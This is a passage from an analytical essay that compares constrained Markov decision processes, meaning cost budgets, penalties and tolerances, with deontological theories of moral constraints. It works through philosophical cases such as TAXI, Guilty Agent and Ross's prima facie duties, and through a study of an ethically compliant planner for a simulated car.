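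In this report's terms, that is a single-step CMDP. The filter is a budget of 0.0001 on expected killings, and the second stage maximizes reward minus a fixed penalty. This defense of absolute duties uses nearly the same formula as a design for safe robots. The theory also shares a weakness with the van's policy. If a gun with 99 of its 100 chambers loaded is aimed at someone called Amber, pulling the trigger is clearly forbidden. But an agent could toss 14 coins and pull the trigger only if they all come up heads. The chance of killing her is then $0.99\times0.5^{14}\approx0.00006$, which passes the filter, and if not shooting might lead to enough other deaths, the theory requires the gamble. Barrington finds this hard to justify and doubts that any absolutist who accepts small risks can avoid it. A zero budget on the act of shooting does avoid it, since any chance of a forbidden act has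 a positive expected cost.

Barrington leaves open what an agent should do if the filter removes every option, and the same question arises when a CMDP has no permitted policy. In a later paper, he replaces the filter with rounding. The agent rounds each act's expected breach of duty to the nearest multiple of some number, prefers the act with the smallest rounded breach, and breaks ties by expected value. Small risks round to zero. If all the options are dangerous, those with similar risks usually round to the same figure, and the agent can choose the one that does the most good.

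Both versions judge acts one at a time, so an agent can divide a large risk into small ones. Ten thousand acts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone would all pass the filter, and together they would kill one person on average. Barrington notices this problem and suggests making the rounding finer as the agent takes more risks.

### What a small budget guarantees

A cost budget handles divided risks without any adjustment, because it adds them up. Let the cost count violations, 1 for each, with no discounting, and let $N$ be the number of violations in an episode. Then

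$$\Pr(N\ge1)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[N]\;\le\;d.$$

With a budget of 0.01, the chance of any violation in an episode is at most 1%, no matter how many acts the episode contains or how the risk is spread over them. If each act carries a 0.001 risk of violation, the budget allows at most ten. A threshold of 0.001 per act allows any number of these acts, and an agent that performs a thousand of them independently has a 63% chance of at least one violation.

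This also resolves the doctor's contradiction. Treating both patients has an expected 0.06 harms, which exceeds a budget of 0.05 for the two together. She may treat one of them, or treat one and then treat the other with probability two thirds. Because the budget applies to whole plans, it never permits two acts separately while forbidding the pair. It doesn't determine which patient should go without treatment, and a maximizer would choose based on reward.

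Three conditions limit the guarantee. The budget must be below 1, because a bound of 1 or more doesn't restrict a probability. The budget of 25 that Tetteh and Fleming used allows a violation in every episode. The cost must also be undiscounted. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation at step 459 or later has a discounted cost below 0.01, so an agent could commit one in every episode and still meet a budget of 0.01. And the bound applies only to a single episode. Over a hundred independent episodes, each with a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one is again 63%.

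Even within a single episode, a 1% bound can cover two very different kinds of conduct. One van drives carefully and has a 1% chance of an accident on each run. Another meets a person in its way on one run in a hundred, and each time knowingly drives into them to save time. Both have an expected cost of 0.01. Barrington's filter would stop the second van, because at the moment of choice the chance of hitting the person is close to 1. The budget allows it because the expected cost is averaged over all runs, including the 99 in a hundred on which nobody is in the way.

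Since a CMDP can have several costs, a designer can combine the two approaches. One cost counts acts that the van must never knowingly do, such as pushing through a crowd, and has a budget of zero. The other counts accidents and has a budget of 0.01. If some policy can meet both limits, the van never pushes through a crowd, even at random, and the total chance of an accident on a run stays within 1%. But the designer has to sort the acts in advance. Edging forward at walking pace while people are still crossing is neither an obvious assault nor an ordinary traffic risk, and whether the van may do it depends on which of the two costs the designer assigns to it.

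## Whose violations does the cost count, and over what time?

In the van's problem, the cost counts only what the van does, but the definition of a CMDP doesn't require this. The designer can assign a cost $c(s,a)$ to any state of the world, including one that somebody else brought about, and a policy then meets a budget of zero only if nobody brings that state about. So the designer has to decide whose violations to count, as well as how large the total may be.

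### Anyone's broken promises or one's own

Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, uses a case called TAXI. Sylvia has promised to be at a friend's birthday party at 2 pm and has hailed the last taxi. Two strangers need it to keep similar promises at the other end of town. Anyone who accepts a constraint on breaking promises thinks that Sylvia must take the taxi, although the strangers will then break two promises and she would break only one by giving it up.

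Let $g$ be the probability that Sylvia gives up the taxi. One designer assigns a cost of 1 to every promise that anyone fails to keep, so the expected cost is $g+2(1-g)=2-g$. Another counts only Sylvia's own broken promises, so the expected cost is $g$.

| Budget | If the cost counts everyone's broken promises | If it counts only Sylvia's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No policy meets the budget | She must take the taxi |
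| 0.5 | No policy meets the budget | She may give it up at most half the time |
| 1 | She must give it up | She may do either |
| 1.5 | She must give it up at least half the time | She may do either |
| 2 | She may do either | She may do either |

The budget sets a minimum on how often Sylvia breaks her promise under the first cost, and a maximum under the second. Tightening the first budget from 2 to 1 therefore pushes her further towards the act that the constraint forbids. No policy meets the first budget if it is set to zero, and a Lagrangian method would push her to give up the taxi every time. With the same kind of cost, Nozick's sheriff would frame the innocent man. A zero budget makes a side constraint only if the cost is agent-relative, which means it counts only the agent's own violations.

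Counting everyone's violations also makes the agent's allowance depend on how other people behave. Suppose the van's cost counts every pedestrian whom any vehicle endangers at the crossing, with a budget of 0.2 per run on average, and other drivers endanger 0.15 per run whatever the van does. The van may endanger 0.05 per run. If the police persuade the other drivers to stop endangering pedestrians, the van may endanger 0.2 per run, four times as many as before.

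A designer can still attach an agent-relative cost to states, as long as the state records who did what. "A pedestrian is hurt" and "the van has hurt a pedestrian" are both states, but only the second identifies the van's conduct. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, adapts two cases from the philosopher Thomas Nagel that differ in who hurts a child. In the first, you are taking an injured stranger to hospital when your car breaks down. The only way to get another car is to twist a child's arm until her frightened grandmother comes out of a locked room with the keys. Steuwer thinks you may not do it. In the second, you are driving the stranger to hospital and see the grandmother about to twist the child's arm. Steuwer thinks you need not stop. The child suffers the same pain in both cases, so a cost on her pain would be the same in both. To put a cost on acts instead, the designer must first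 decide which acts count as doing the harm, because the CMDP does not determine that.

A cost that is the same for every agent might still produce a constraint. Hammerton discusses Tom Dougherty's suggestion that each agent must ensure that nobody breaks a promise in order to prevent others from breaking more promises. The corresponding cost is 1 for each promise that anyone breaks for that reason. This gives the right answer in TAXI, because the strangers would not be breaking their promises to prevent anything. But suppose two other people are each about to break a promise for that reason, and Sylvia can stop them only by breaking one of her own. Refusing now costs 2 and breaking her promise costs 1, so the cost favors breaking a promise to prevent more violations of the same kind. The same problem arose in the case of people killing innocents to quell riots. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity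 and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, rejects the idea that deontology can be agent-neutral.

Counting only the agent's own acts has a drawback too. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), a blog post, describes someone who kills one person to prevent five murders by others. The cost is 1 whether the five survive or die anyway. Yet the post says, surely rightly, that once he has killed the one, we should hope very strongly that the five survive. A designer can allow for this by penalizing killings by others in the reward and limiting the agent's own killings through the cost, with a budget of zero. The agent then won't kill to save the five but will save them by any innocent means.

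The post argues that deontologists cannot fit this hope into a consistent set of preferences. They must prefer five murders to one killing that prevents them. They should also vastly prefer that killing to one that fails to prevent the murders, which leaves six dead. They must then vastly prefer five murders to six, although the two outcomes differ by only one ordinary murder. The zero-budget agent avoids the contradiction because it ranks any killing of its own as worse than any number by others. That ranking is harder to accept in a designer, who is a bystander to all six killings. A reader replied that a bystander may prefer the outcome in which the five are saved and still think the killing wrong. The post's author answered that if everyone should want the agent to act wrongly, it is unclear why the wrongness matters.

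### One broken promise now or two next week

Suppose the designer counts only Sylvia's own broken promises. The total still sums her violations over time, so breaking one promise can be offset by not breaking another. Hammerton tests this with two cases in which she has made comparable promises to Asha, Beth and César and cannot keep them all. In SYNCHRONIC, all three promises fall due now, and she can keep either her promise to César or her promises to both Asha and Beth. In DIACHRONIC, her promise to César falls due now and the other two fall due next week. If she keeps her promise to César, she will have to break the other two.

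He distinguishes four rules that all tell Sylvia to take the taxi:

- The plain rule: do not break promises.
- The ability rule: do not break promises when you are able not to.
- The lifetime rule: minimize your own promise-breaking.
- The momentary rule: at each moment, minimize your promise-breaking at that moment.

To write these for an MDP, let $c(s,a)$ be the number of promises the agent breaks at this step, and define

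$$Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

$Q$ is the smallest number of promises the agent can expect to break from now on if it starts with act $a$. In DIACHRONIC, breaking César's promise has $c=1$ and $Q=1$, and keeping it has $c=0$ and $Q=2$.

| Rule | Which acts it permits | SYNCHRONIC | DIACHRONIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Those with $Q=0$ | Both options are wrong | Both options are wrong |
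| Ability | Those with $Q=0$, if there are any; otherwise it is silent | No verdict | No verdict |
| Lifetime | Those with the lowest $Q$ | Break César's promise | Break César's promise |
| Momentary | Those with the lowest $c$ | Break César's promise | Keep César's and break two next week |

(Hammerton also considers a reading on which Sylvia does have the ability to keep her promises, because she could keep each one taken alone. The ability rule then agrees with the plain rule.)

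A cost budget gives another set of verdicts. Let $b$ be the probability that Sylvia breaks her promise to César in DIACHRONIC. Her expected number of broken promises is $b+2(1-b)=2-b$, so a budget of $d$ requires $b\ge 2-d$. If $d$ is 0, or anything else below 1, no policy is permitted. With $d=1$ she must break her promise to César. With $d=1.5$ she must break it with probability at least 0.5, and with $d=2$ any choice of $b$ is permitted. If César's job pays a little more than the other two together, a reward-maximizing Sylvia with a budget of 2 breaks two promises when she could break only one.

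The budget therefore caps the total that the lifetime rule requires her to minimize. The two agree only when the budget equals the smallest achievable total, $d^*=\min_\pi J_c(\pi)$. A designer could arrange this by first finding $d^*$ and then maximizing reward with $d=d^*$. The value of $d^*$ is 1 in DIACHRONIC, and it is 0 in TAXI if only Sylvia's own promises count.

This repair also stops the agent from offsetting violations in one situation with good conduct in another. Minimizing expected cost alone is an ordinary MDP, so a policy that achieves the minimum overall also achieves it from every state the agent reaches. But the lifetime rule can still require the agent to commit one violation now to avoid two of its own later.

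Discounting can reverse this verdict. If each day has a discount factor of 0.9, a promise broken in a week counts $0.9^7\approx0.48$ times as much as one broken today. Two such promises count about 0.96, slightly less than one broken today, so an agent that minimizes the discounted total keeps César's promise and breaks the other two. As the discount factor falls towards zero, only the present step counts, and an agent that minimizes the total afresh at every state follows the momentary rule. The discount factor, which engineers usually choose to make learning easier, can thus determine which of two readings of a moral constraint the agent follows.

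Removing forbidden acts is not enough to settle the matter either. The planner in the previous section deletes forbidden acts and then any act that might lead to a dead end, so it deletes both of Sylvia's options, in line with the plain rule. A simpler filter checks only the present step. It blocks breaking César's promise today, because keeping it is possible, but next week no permitted act is left. If the filter then falls back on the act with the lowest present cost, it follows the momentary rule throughout.

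The momentary rule also has a gap, which Hammerton describes in his thesis. Suppose an easy task today would ensure that you keep a promise next week. Skipping it breaks no promise today, so the momentary rule doesn't require it, although you plainly ought to do it. Hammerton proposes using the lifetime rule to choose whenever the momentary rule permits more than one act. In the MDP, the agent would choose the act with the lowest $Q$ among those with the lowest $c$.

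### Advice when no option is clean

Hammerton argues that only the lifetime and momentary rules are serious candidates, because the plain and ability rules give Sylvia no basis for choosing between her options. Her promises are comparable, and her options differ in how many of them she breaks. He allows that morality may provide no basis for choosing in other cases. One is a mother whom a camp guard orders to choose which of her twins will die, since nothing favours either child. Another is someone torn between caring for his mother and joining the Resistance, if the two duties cannot be compared. The problem for the plain and ability rules is worse if Sylvia has a third option of breaking all three promises. All three options are then wrong under the plain rule, and none is wrong under the ability rule.

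A CMDP with a budget of zero has the same trouble. Before training, a planner can report that no policy meets the budget, but that gives Sylvia no more guidance than the plain rule does. A designer could tell the machine to minimize the total whenever zero is out of reach. Hammerton considers the corresponding move in ethics, which keeps the plain rule and lets the lifetime rule override it when they conflict. He objects that the plain rule is then redundant, since the lifetime rule alone gives the same verdicts in every case. The same is true in the CMDP, because if $d^*$ is zero, minimizing the total already rules out every violation.

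The plain rule would still have a role if it continued to count Sylvia's act as wrong while a second rule determined which wrong she should choose. Logicians call this second rule a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies to someone who is going to break a duty anyway. Hammerton points out that such obligations lead to paradoxes that logicians still dispute. He also thinks that combining the two rules misidentifies the wrongful act. If Sylvia recklessly made promises she couldn't keep, she acted wrongly when she made them, and breaking the fewest is now the best thing she can do.

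Some deontologists instead refuse to add up the interests of different people, because they think doing so fails to respect each person. They would have Sylvia toss a coin so that everyone has an equal chance. Others prefer a lottery weighted by the size of each group. The coin leads to 1.5 broken promises on average, and the weighted lottery, in which César wins a third of the time, leads to about 1.33. An agent with a budget of 1.5 and a slight preference for César's job also breaks today's promise half the time, but the match with the coin is a coincidence. If ten promises fall due next week instead of two, the coin still gives even odds, while the budget of 1.5 requires the agent to break today's promise at least 94% of the time. Hammerton rejects both the coin and the lottery because it is common sense that, other things being equal, the numbers count. That seems fair given his method,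 since common sense is the main reason for believing in constraints.

Christa Johnson offers a way to keep the plain rule. As Hammerton describes her view, every option in SYNCHRONIC is wrong, yet Sylvia ought to break one promise rather than two because the balance of moral reasons favours it. Calling an act "wrong", in her sense, means that someone has a complaint and that guilt is appropriate. Hammerton replies with the example of a person who admits in advance that he will have to break a promise, apologizes, offers to make up for it and is forgiven. When he then breaks it, further guilt seems out of place. The example is persuasive for promises, where the promisee can release the promisor, but much less so for killing, where the victim can rarely forgive anyone beforehand. Hammerton concedes that such cases are harder to imagine.

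He extends the argument to killing with the example of an anarchist who starts to throw a grenade and regrets it too late to stop his arm. The anarchist can still flick his wrist, and the direction he chooses determines whether he kills one person or two. It is hard to deny that he should kill one. But this shows only that the numbers matter when the agent will violate the constraint whatever he does. It doesn't settle whether he may kill someone now to avoid killing more people later.

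### Killing one to stop oneself killing five

Many deontologists answer Scheffler's paradox by saying that a constraint gives each agent a reason not to kill, and no reason to minimize killings by everyone. In *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, Johnson (2019) points out that this answer does not tell an agent what to do when killing one person would prevent that same agent from killing five. She rejects the view that the agent may then minimize his own violations, and defends constraints that are relative to time as well as to agents, so that they concern what he does now. A lifetime sum of costs is the wrong model for such a constraint, even if it counts only the agent's own acts.

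Steuwer reports that Johnson supports this with an "appeal to full relativity", the claim that every reason for making constraints agent-relative is also a reason for making them time-relative. Steuwer disagrees, arguing that a person is equally responsible for every part of her life and that the boundary between today and tomorrow matters far less morally than the boundary between two people. He also asks whether an hour's gap between two killings, or even a moment's, would matter if a year's gap does.

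This objection applies in practice to decision processes, because the designer chooses how long each step lasts. If a step is a day, the momentary rule requires Sylvia to keep César's promise in DIACHRONIC. If a step is a fortnight, all three promises fall due in the same step, so the case becomes SYNCHRONIC and the rule requires her to break it, even though the promises are the same.

Côté (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, takes the opposite view from Johnson. He argues that people have a duty to violate a smaller number of rights when this is necessary to avoid later violating a larger number that are at least as stringent. He derives this duty from widely accepted requirements that a person's choices be consistent over time.

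A variation on DIACHRONIC shows how a rule about the present can make choices inconsistent. Suppose César's job, due on Monday, would use up the paint that Sylvia needs for Asha and Beth. On Sunday she could lock the paint in a store that won't open until Tuesday. Neither locking it up nor leaving it out breaks a promise on Sunday, so the lifetime rule has to break the tie. If she still has the paint on Monday, the momentary rule will require her to use it for César, and she will go on to break two promises. If she takes this as given, instead of assuming, as $Q$ does, that she will minimize her total from Monday on, the lifetime rule requires her to lock up the paint, because she will then break only one promise. So on Sunday she has a duty to stop herself from doing what will be her duty on Monday. The conflict arises because the momentary rule gives special weight to whichever moment is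 the present, whereas Haviv's agent changed its plan partway through because its budget averaged over paths it could no longer take. An agent that minimizes its undiscounted lifetime total has no such conflict.

A defender of the momentary rule could reply that Sylvia already wrongs César on Sunday, by making her promise to him impossible to keep. If so, the rule forbids locking up the paint on Sunday, and the inconsistency disappears. The reply is attractive, but it shows that the momentary rule needs a theory of when a violation takes place.

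The same question decides a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, which Steuwer calls Guilty Agent. A man has set a bomb that will kill five people, and then repents. He can save them only by shooting a sixth person and putting the body over the bomb. Most writers think he may not do this. A designer could count the five deaths as a cost when the bomb goes off. Then shooting adds 1 to the man's total and refraining adds 5, so an agent that minimizes its own total shoots. Or the designer could count them when the man sets the bomb. By the time he repents, that cost is the same whatever he does next, so shooting adds 1, refraining adds nothing, and the agent refrains. Both totals count only his own killings over his whole life, and they differ only in when the five deaths are counted.

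Steuwer's argument supports the earlier date. He says that the man has already set the bomb and must now choose between killing one person and letting five die. Whether setting the bomb turns out to have been a killing still depends on what the man does, but he can no longer choose whether to set it. Steuwer thinks that the question "What should I do?" should guide a decision, and that "What should it be the case that I will have done?" should not. Someone who asks the second question is keeping a scorecard of his own moral record, which is what a cumulative cost is, and is showing too much concern with himself and too little with the person he is about to shoot.

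But if the cost counts the five deaths when the man sets the bomb, the constraint gives him no reason to defuse it, even if he could do so safely, because letting it go off adds nothing to his cost. Steuwer accounts for this by saying that people have special obligations to those they have endangered, which can require a great deal of them but cannot override a third person's claim not to be killed. In a CMDP, a designer could reward the agent for rescuing people it has endangered and keep the budget for killing at zero. The man would then defuse the bomb if he could, but he still wouldn't shoot anyone to smother it.

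Steuwer accepts the scorecard when no person would be harmed. If the bomb threatened five paintings by Magritte, the man could shield them with one equally good painting by Monet, because nobody has a claim that he leave that painting alone. A limit on the agent's total makes sense for paintings, as it does for units of energy. But Steuwer argues that the man owes something to each of the five people separately. The man has to compare each one's claim with the claim of the person he would shoot, and repeating that comparison five times doesn't change its result.

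Steuwer judges each act separately, which he distinguishes from judging each moment separately. This avoids Johnson's problem with short intervals, because a stabbing that takes several seconds is still one act. The designer of an MDP can't avoid the problem so easily, because the designer chooses what counts as a step, and a single human act may span a thousand steps.

Which reading deontologists should want depends partly on why they believe in constraints. Hammerton notes in his thesis that those who appeal to the agent's integrity or clean hands, such as David McNaughton and Piers Rawling, often accept that agents must minimize their own violations. Those who appeal to the inviolability of the victim, such as Kamm, usually hold that an agent may not sacrifice anyone to avoid committing more violations later. The second group better explains why it would be wrong to shoot the sixth person,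 who gains nothing from the killer committing fewer violations overall.

If Hammerton is right that constraints are maximizing rules, adding up an agent's violations is less of a defect than it first appears, because the lifetime rule also adds them up. But he doesn't choose between the lifetime and momentary rules in the 2020 paper, and under the momentary rule the sum would still be a mistake. Hammerton also thinks his conclusion favours agent-relative consequentialism, on which each person should bring about the outcome that is best relative to that person, with their own violations counting as especially bad. Douglas Portmore's broad definition counts a theory as consequentialist if it is concerned only with bringing about outcomes according to some ranking, whether or not the ranking measures goodness. If one accepts that definition, a consequentialist account of constraints follows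 directly from Hammerton's conclusion. On a more traditional definition, a deontologist can accept a maximizing rule and deny that what it maximizes is valuable.

Hammerton's argument supports a cost budget only where some violation is unavoidable. When Sylvia can keep all three promises, the plain, ability and lifetime rules all require her to keep them, and so does the momentary rule when supplemented by the lifetime rule. But a budget of 2 lets her break two of them for a slightly better-paid job.

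## Do moral theories that allow exceptions fit a budget better?

Hammerton's rules allow Sylvia no exceptions when she can keep all her promises. Few people are so strict about promises. Someone who has promised to meet a friend and passes a serious accident on the way should stop and help, even though they could keep the promise by driving on. A budget above zero allows some violations, so it may suit a moral theory that also does.

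The accident is an example from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he held that people have several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, making amends, helping others and not harming them. Each counts for or against an act, but none always outweighs the others, so when they conflict a person has to judge which is weightiest in the circumstances. Ross was not a consequentialist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Consequentializing* cites him for the view that breaking a promise is wrong even if it would do exactly as much good as keeping it.

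Moderate deontology, which philosophers often call threshold deontology, also allows exceptions when the good at stake passes some threshold. *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* argues that the constraint still applies above the threshold. Someone who rightly kills one person to save a great many infringes the constraint but does not violate it, because "violation" here means a wrongful infringement. Without that distinction, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects, the theory treats the people it sacrifices as expendable once the threshold is reached. Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, reports Alexander's more basic worry that thresholds are arbitrary additions meant to save deontology from counterexamples.

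A cost budget seems to suit both views. It keeps duties separate from the agent's job and puts different duties on one scale, so a planner can compare them when they conflict. An act also still has its cost when the agent has good reason to do it, much as a justified infringement is still an infringement.

### A car with duties

In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) built a planner on this idea. It maximizes a task's value subject to a moral principle, which classifies each policy as moral or immoral. They offer three such principles and concede that each simplifies the moral theory it is based on.

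The first represents divine command theory, on which acts are right or wrong because a god commands or forbids them. The designer lists forbidden states, and the policy may never take an act that has any chance of leading to one. In the linear program this becomes

$$P(f\mid s,a)\,\rho(s,a)=0\qquad\text{for every state }s\text{, act }a\text{ and forbidden state }f,$$

which has the same effect as a budget of zero, and likewise leaves the policy free in states it never visits.

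The second principle represents Ross's duties. Each state $s$ has a set $\Delta_s$ of duties that the agent neglects by being there, and neglecting duty $\delta$ in state $s$ has a penalty $\varphi(\delta,s)>0$. The expected total must stay within a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge1}\sum_{\delta\in\Delta_{s_t}}\varphi(\delta,s_t)\Bigr]\le\tau.$$

This is a CMDP constraint with the tolerance as its budget, although the definition adds up penalties without discounting and the linear program uses discounted frequencies. The third principle, for virtue ethics, permits an act in a state only if a moral exemplar has performed it there.

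Svegliato and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated car that crosses a city as fast as it can. On each road, the car first sees whether pedestrian traffic is light (probability 0.8) or heavy (0.2), and then drives 10 miles an hour below the speed limit, at the limit, or 10 above it. The car with forbidden states may never speed. In a stricter version, it also may not drive at the limit in heavy traffic. The car with duties has a duty of careful operation, which it neglects by speeding or by driving at the limit in heavy traffic, and a duty of smooth operation, which it neglects by driving below the limit in light traffic. The table shows how much task value each car loses, as a percentage of what an unconstrained car achieves.

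| Moral principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Never speed, and never drive at the limit in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties with tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties with tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties with tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |

The car with a tolerance of 3 loses more on every trip than the car that may never speed, even though only the first may make exceptions. Its duty of careful operation limits how often it may drive at the speed limit past crowds, which the ban on speeding does not do. The loss from following a moral theory therefore depends on what the theory covers as well as on how strict it is.

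A car with duties and a tolerance of zero must drive at the limit in light traffic and slowly in heavy traffic. The car under the stricter ban does the same, because it has no reason to go slower, so its row also shows the loss at zero tolerance. On the first trip, the first three units of tolerance recover 5.1 percentage points, the next three 4.1 and the last three slightly less, as expected if the car neglects its duties first where that saves the most time.

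In Svegliato and colleagues' example, a car with a tolerance of 9 neglects its duties only on the first road of its route, Gray Street. There it drives at the speed limit even when pedestrian traffic is heavy, and sometimes speeds when it is light. If Gray Street is an ordinary city street, this is probably because the same increase in speed saves more time on a slow road. Driving at 25 miles an hour instead of 15 saves 96 seconds a mile, while driving at 75 instead of 65 on a highway saves about 7. An optimizer will therefore tend to use its tolerance on slow streets, which are also where people walk.

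The experiment is an incomplete test of Ross's theory because the car's duties never conflict. The car can always fulfil both by driving at the speed limit when traffic is light and slowly when it is heavy. The tolerance lets it neglect a duty in order to arrive sooner. Ross weighed duties against other duties, and it is hard to see saving a few seconds on a commute as a duty.

### "At most once", but also "never"

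Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to design a car that met moral requirements. The car could speed in light traffic or drive at the limit in heavy traffic at most once per trip on average, and it could never speed in heavy traffic. Each expert did the task twice, in random order, once by changing the reward function and once by setting penalties and a tolerance. With penalties and a tolerance, every expert produced a policy that was optimal for the task and met the requirements. With the reward function, most failed, some because the car broke the rules too often and others because it was needlessly slow. Development took an average of 24 minutes with penalties and a tolerance, and 45 minutes with the reward function.

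Seven people is a small sample, but the direction of the result is believable because a designer who adjusts rewards has to guess which penalty will produce the right number of violations. The comparison favors budgets over hand-tuned penalties, but it does not show that a budget captures a moral theory. The optimal policies are evidence against that, since the experts had to allow at most one violation on average and all the optimal policies committed exactly one.

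Can one finite penalty and one tolerance express the "never"? Give each of the two milder acts a penalty of 1, give speeding in heavy traffic a penalty of $K$, and set the tolerance to 1. If $x$ is the expected number of milder acts per trip and $y$ the expected number of severe ones, the constraint is

$$x+Ky\le1.$$

For any finite $K$, this permits some severe acts. With $K=1{,}000$, the car may speed through heavy traffic once in a thousand trips.

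The best policy may not use that permission. Suppose a milder act saves 10 seconds and a severe one saves 30. If the car has enough chances to use up its tolerance on milder acts, any $K$ above 3 keeps it from committing severe ones. It always has enough chances in the experts' city, because every road offers one whatever the traffic. But suppose that only four trips in ten include a road with pedestrians, and none includes more than one. The milder acts then use at most 0.4 of the tolerance, and the car uses the rest to replace some of them with severe ones. With $K=1{,}000$, it speeds through heavy traffic about once in 1,700 trips.

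A large enough finite penalty does express "never" if the policy may not randomize. Heavy traffic has a probability of 0.2 on each road, so a car that always speeds through it on one road incurs an expected penalty of at least $0.2K$, which exceeds the tolerance of 1 if $K$ is above 5. However, the linear program allows random choices. With $K=6$, the car could speed on five out of six occasions when it met heavy traffic on that road and stay within the tolerance, since $0.2\times6\times\tfrac56=1$.

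The planner already allows a better solution. Svegliato and colleagues note that a designer can require a policy to satisfy several moral principles at once, which they suggest for cases where the people affected disagree. Here, the designer could express the requirement exactly by making speeding in heavy traffic a forbidden state and applying the tolerance only to the milder acts. The absolute ban would then come entirely from the forbidden state, not from the tolerance.

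### Weighing duties with a shared tolerance

To see how a tolerance handles a real conflict of duties, suppose a robot has promised to deliver someone's medicine every day. On one day in ten, it meets an injured stranger and cannot both help and deliver. Missing a delivery has a penalty of 2, and leaving the stranger has a penalty of 5. If those weights are right, the robot should help on those days and deliver on all others. Its expected penalty is then $0.1\times2=0.2$ per day.

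A tolerance of exactly 0.2 permits only this policy, because every other policy has a higher expected penalty. To that extent, Ross's theory fits a budget, but the fit depends on how often the duties conflict. If the robot meets strangers on one day in twenty, the necessary penalty falls to 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 lets it miss a delivery about once every twenty days for no good reason. If it meets them on one day in five, the necessary penalty is 0.4 and no policy meets the tolerance. If a designer sets the tolerance at 2 because an emergency involves a penalty of 2, the robot may miss every delivery, since $0.1\times2+0.9\times2=2$.

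Ross judged each conflict separately. Helping the stranger on Monday justifies missing Monday's delivery but not Tuesday's. A tolerance covers all the days together, so if no emergency happens, the robot is free to neglect its duties in other cases.

The fixed weights are a lesser problem. Ross did not think a formula could settle which duty is weightiest, but the penalty $\varphi(\delta,s)$ can differ from state to state, so a designer can make a promise count for more when the medicine is urgent. The designer must then weigh the duties in advance for every situation the robot may meet.

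### A threshold for each act

Threshold deontology needs a rule that compares what each act risks with what it achieves. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, gives an example of what Kamm calls a specified side constraint, meaning one that spells out exactly which acts it forbids. Let $n(s,a)$ be the chance that an act murders someone, and $\ell(s,a)$ the number of lives it saves. The act is permitted only if

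$$\ell(s,a)\ge1{,}000\,n(s,a).$$

In Portmore's illustration, Paola can spin a wheel that is certain to save 499 people but has a 0.5 chance of killing Aditya, an innocent bystander. She may not spin it, because imposing a risk of that size is permissible only if doing so saves at least 500 people.

We can compare this rule with a budget of 0.2 killings per episode. The agent's reward is the number of lives it saves, and it can save them only by killing one person for certain.

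| Lives saved by the killing | How often the chance arises | Under Portmore's rule | Under the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Every episode | Never kills | Kills one time in five |
| 2,000 | Every episode | May kill every time | Kills one time in five |
| 2,000 | One episode in ten | May kill every time | Kills every time |

The budget is too lax in the first row and too strict in the second, and it matches the rule in the third only because emergencies are rare. It permits the same amount of killing whether two lives are at stake or two thousand. The agent uses its allowance where killing saves the most lives, so within a single problem its conduct can look like threshold deontology. But the threshold is the multiplier $\lambda^*$, which depends on how many chances the agent happens to have to gain by killing.

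A fixed penalty of 1,000 lives per killing matches Portmore's rule in all three rows. In practice, the penalty should be weighed only against goods that a threshold deontologist would consider serious enough to matter. Otherwise, enough convenience could outweigh it. With that correction, threshold deontology corresponds to a fixed penalty for each violation, while a budget limits the expected total. Portmore's rule sets no limit on the total, so an agent that met a hundred sufficiently grave emergencies could kill in all of them. A designer might therefore still want a cap.

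A designer can enforce the rule with a budget of zero by assigning a cost of 1 to every act that breaks it. Averaging the comparison instead would change its meaning, even though the terms stay the same, because it adds the acts together. Suppose the cost of an act is 1,000 times its expected killings minus the lives it saves, and the budget is still zero. An agent that kills one person to save 10,000 incurs a cost of $-9{,}000$. It can then kill nine people without saving anyone and still meet the budget.

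The zero-cost version is also difficult to apply in practice, because the number of lives that an act saves often depends on what the agent does next. For example, pulling one lever may save 2,000 people only if the agent later pulls another. The designer therefore cannot always determine an act's cost from the state and the act alone.

### Turning prohibitions into goals

If a penalty fits threshold deontology, perhaps the right objective could reproduce any deontological theory. Philosophers call the attempt to do this consequentializing. They take a theory that forbids certain acts and look for a way to rank outcomes so that choosing the best one always gives the same verdicts as the theory.

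The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made an early attempt in 1982 with what he called goal rights. He counted the fulfilment and violation of rights among the things that make outcomes better or worse. On its own, this leads back to Nozick's utilitarianism of rights, since two violations are worse than one. In 1983 Sen therefore let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is judging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe, who could break a promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. A bystander has no reason to prefer that Abe keep his word, but Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he ranks the outcome in which Bert and Carl break theirs above the one in which he breaks his.

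Some philosophers consequentialize because they find it compelling that we should bring about the best outcome, and others do it to show that consequentialist and deontological theories differ only in notation. Lazar does it for a practical reason, which is to apply decision theory to his deontological views. He needs a ranking that gives the right verdicts, and he accepts that it may misrepresent why they are right. Similarly, a designer who writes a prohibition as a cost needs the cost to give the right verdicts, but not to explain them.

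Portmore thinks that anyone who accepts restrictions like the one on breaking promises must take one of two approaches. On the side-constraint approach, some kinds of act are off limits whatever they would achieve. On the teleological approach, avoiding such acts is one of the agent's goals, and other goals can outweigh it. He counts a theory as teleological if the permissibility of an act depends on what the agent could achieve by doing it, compared with refraining. He thinks the theories of threshold deontologists and followers of Ross are teleological in this sense.

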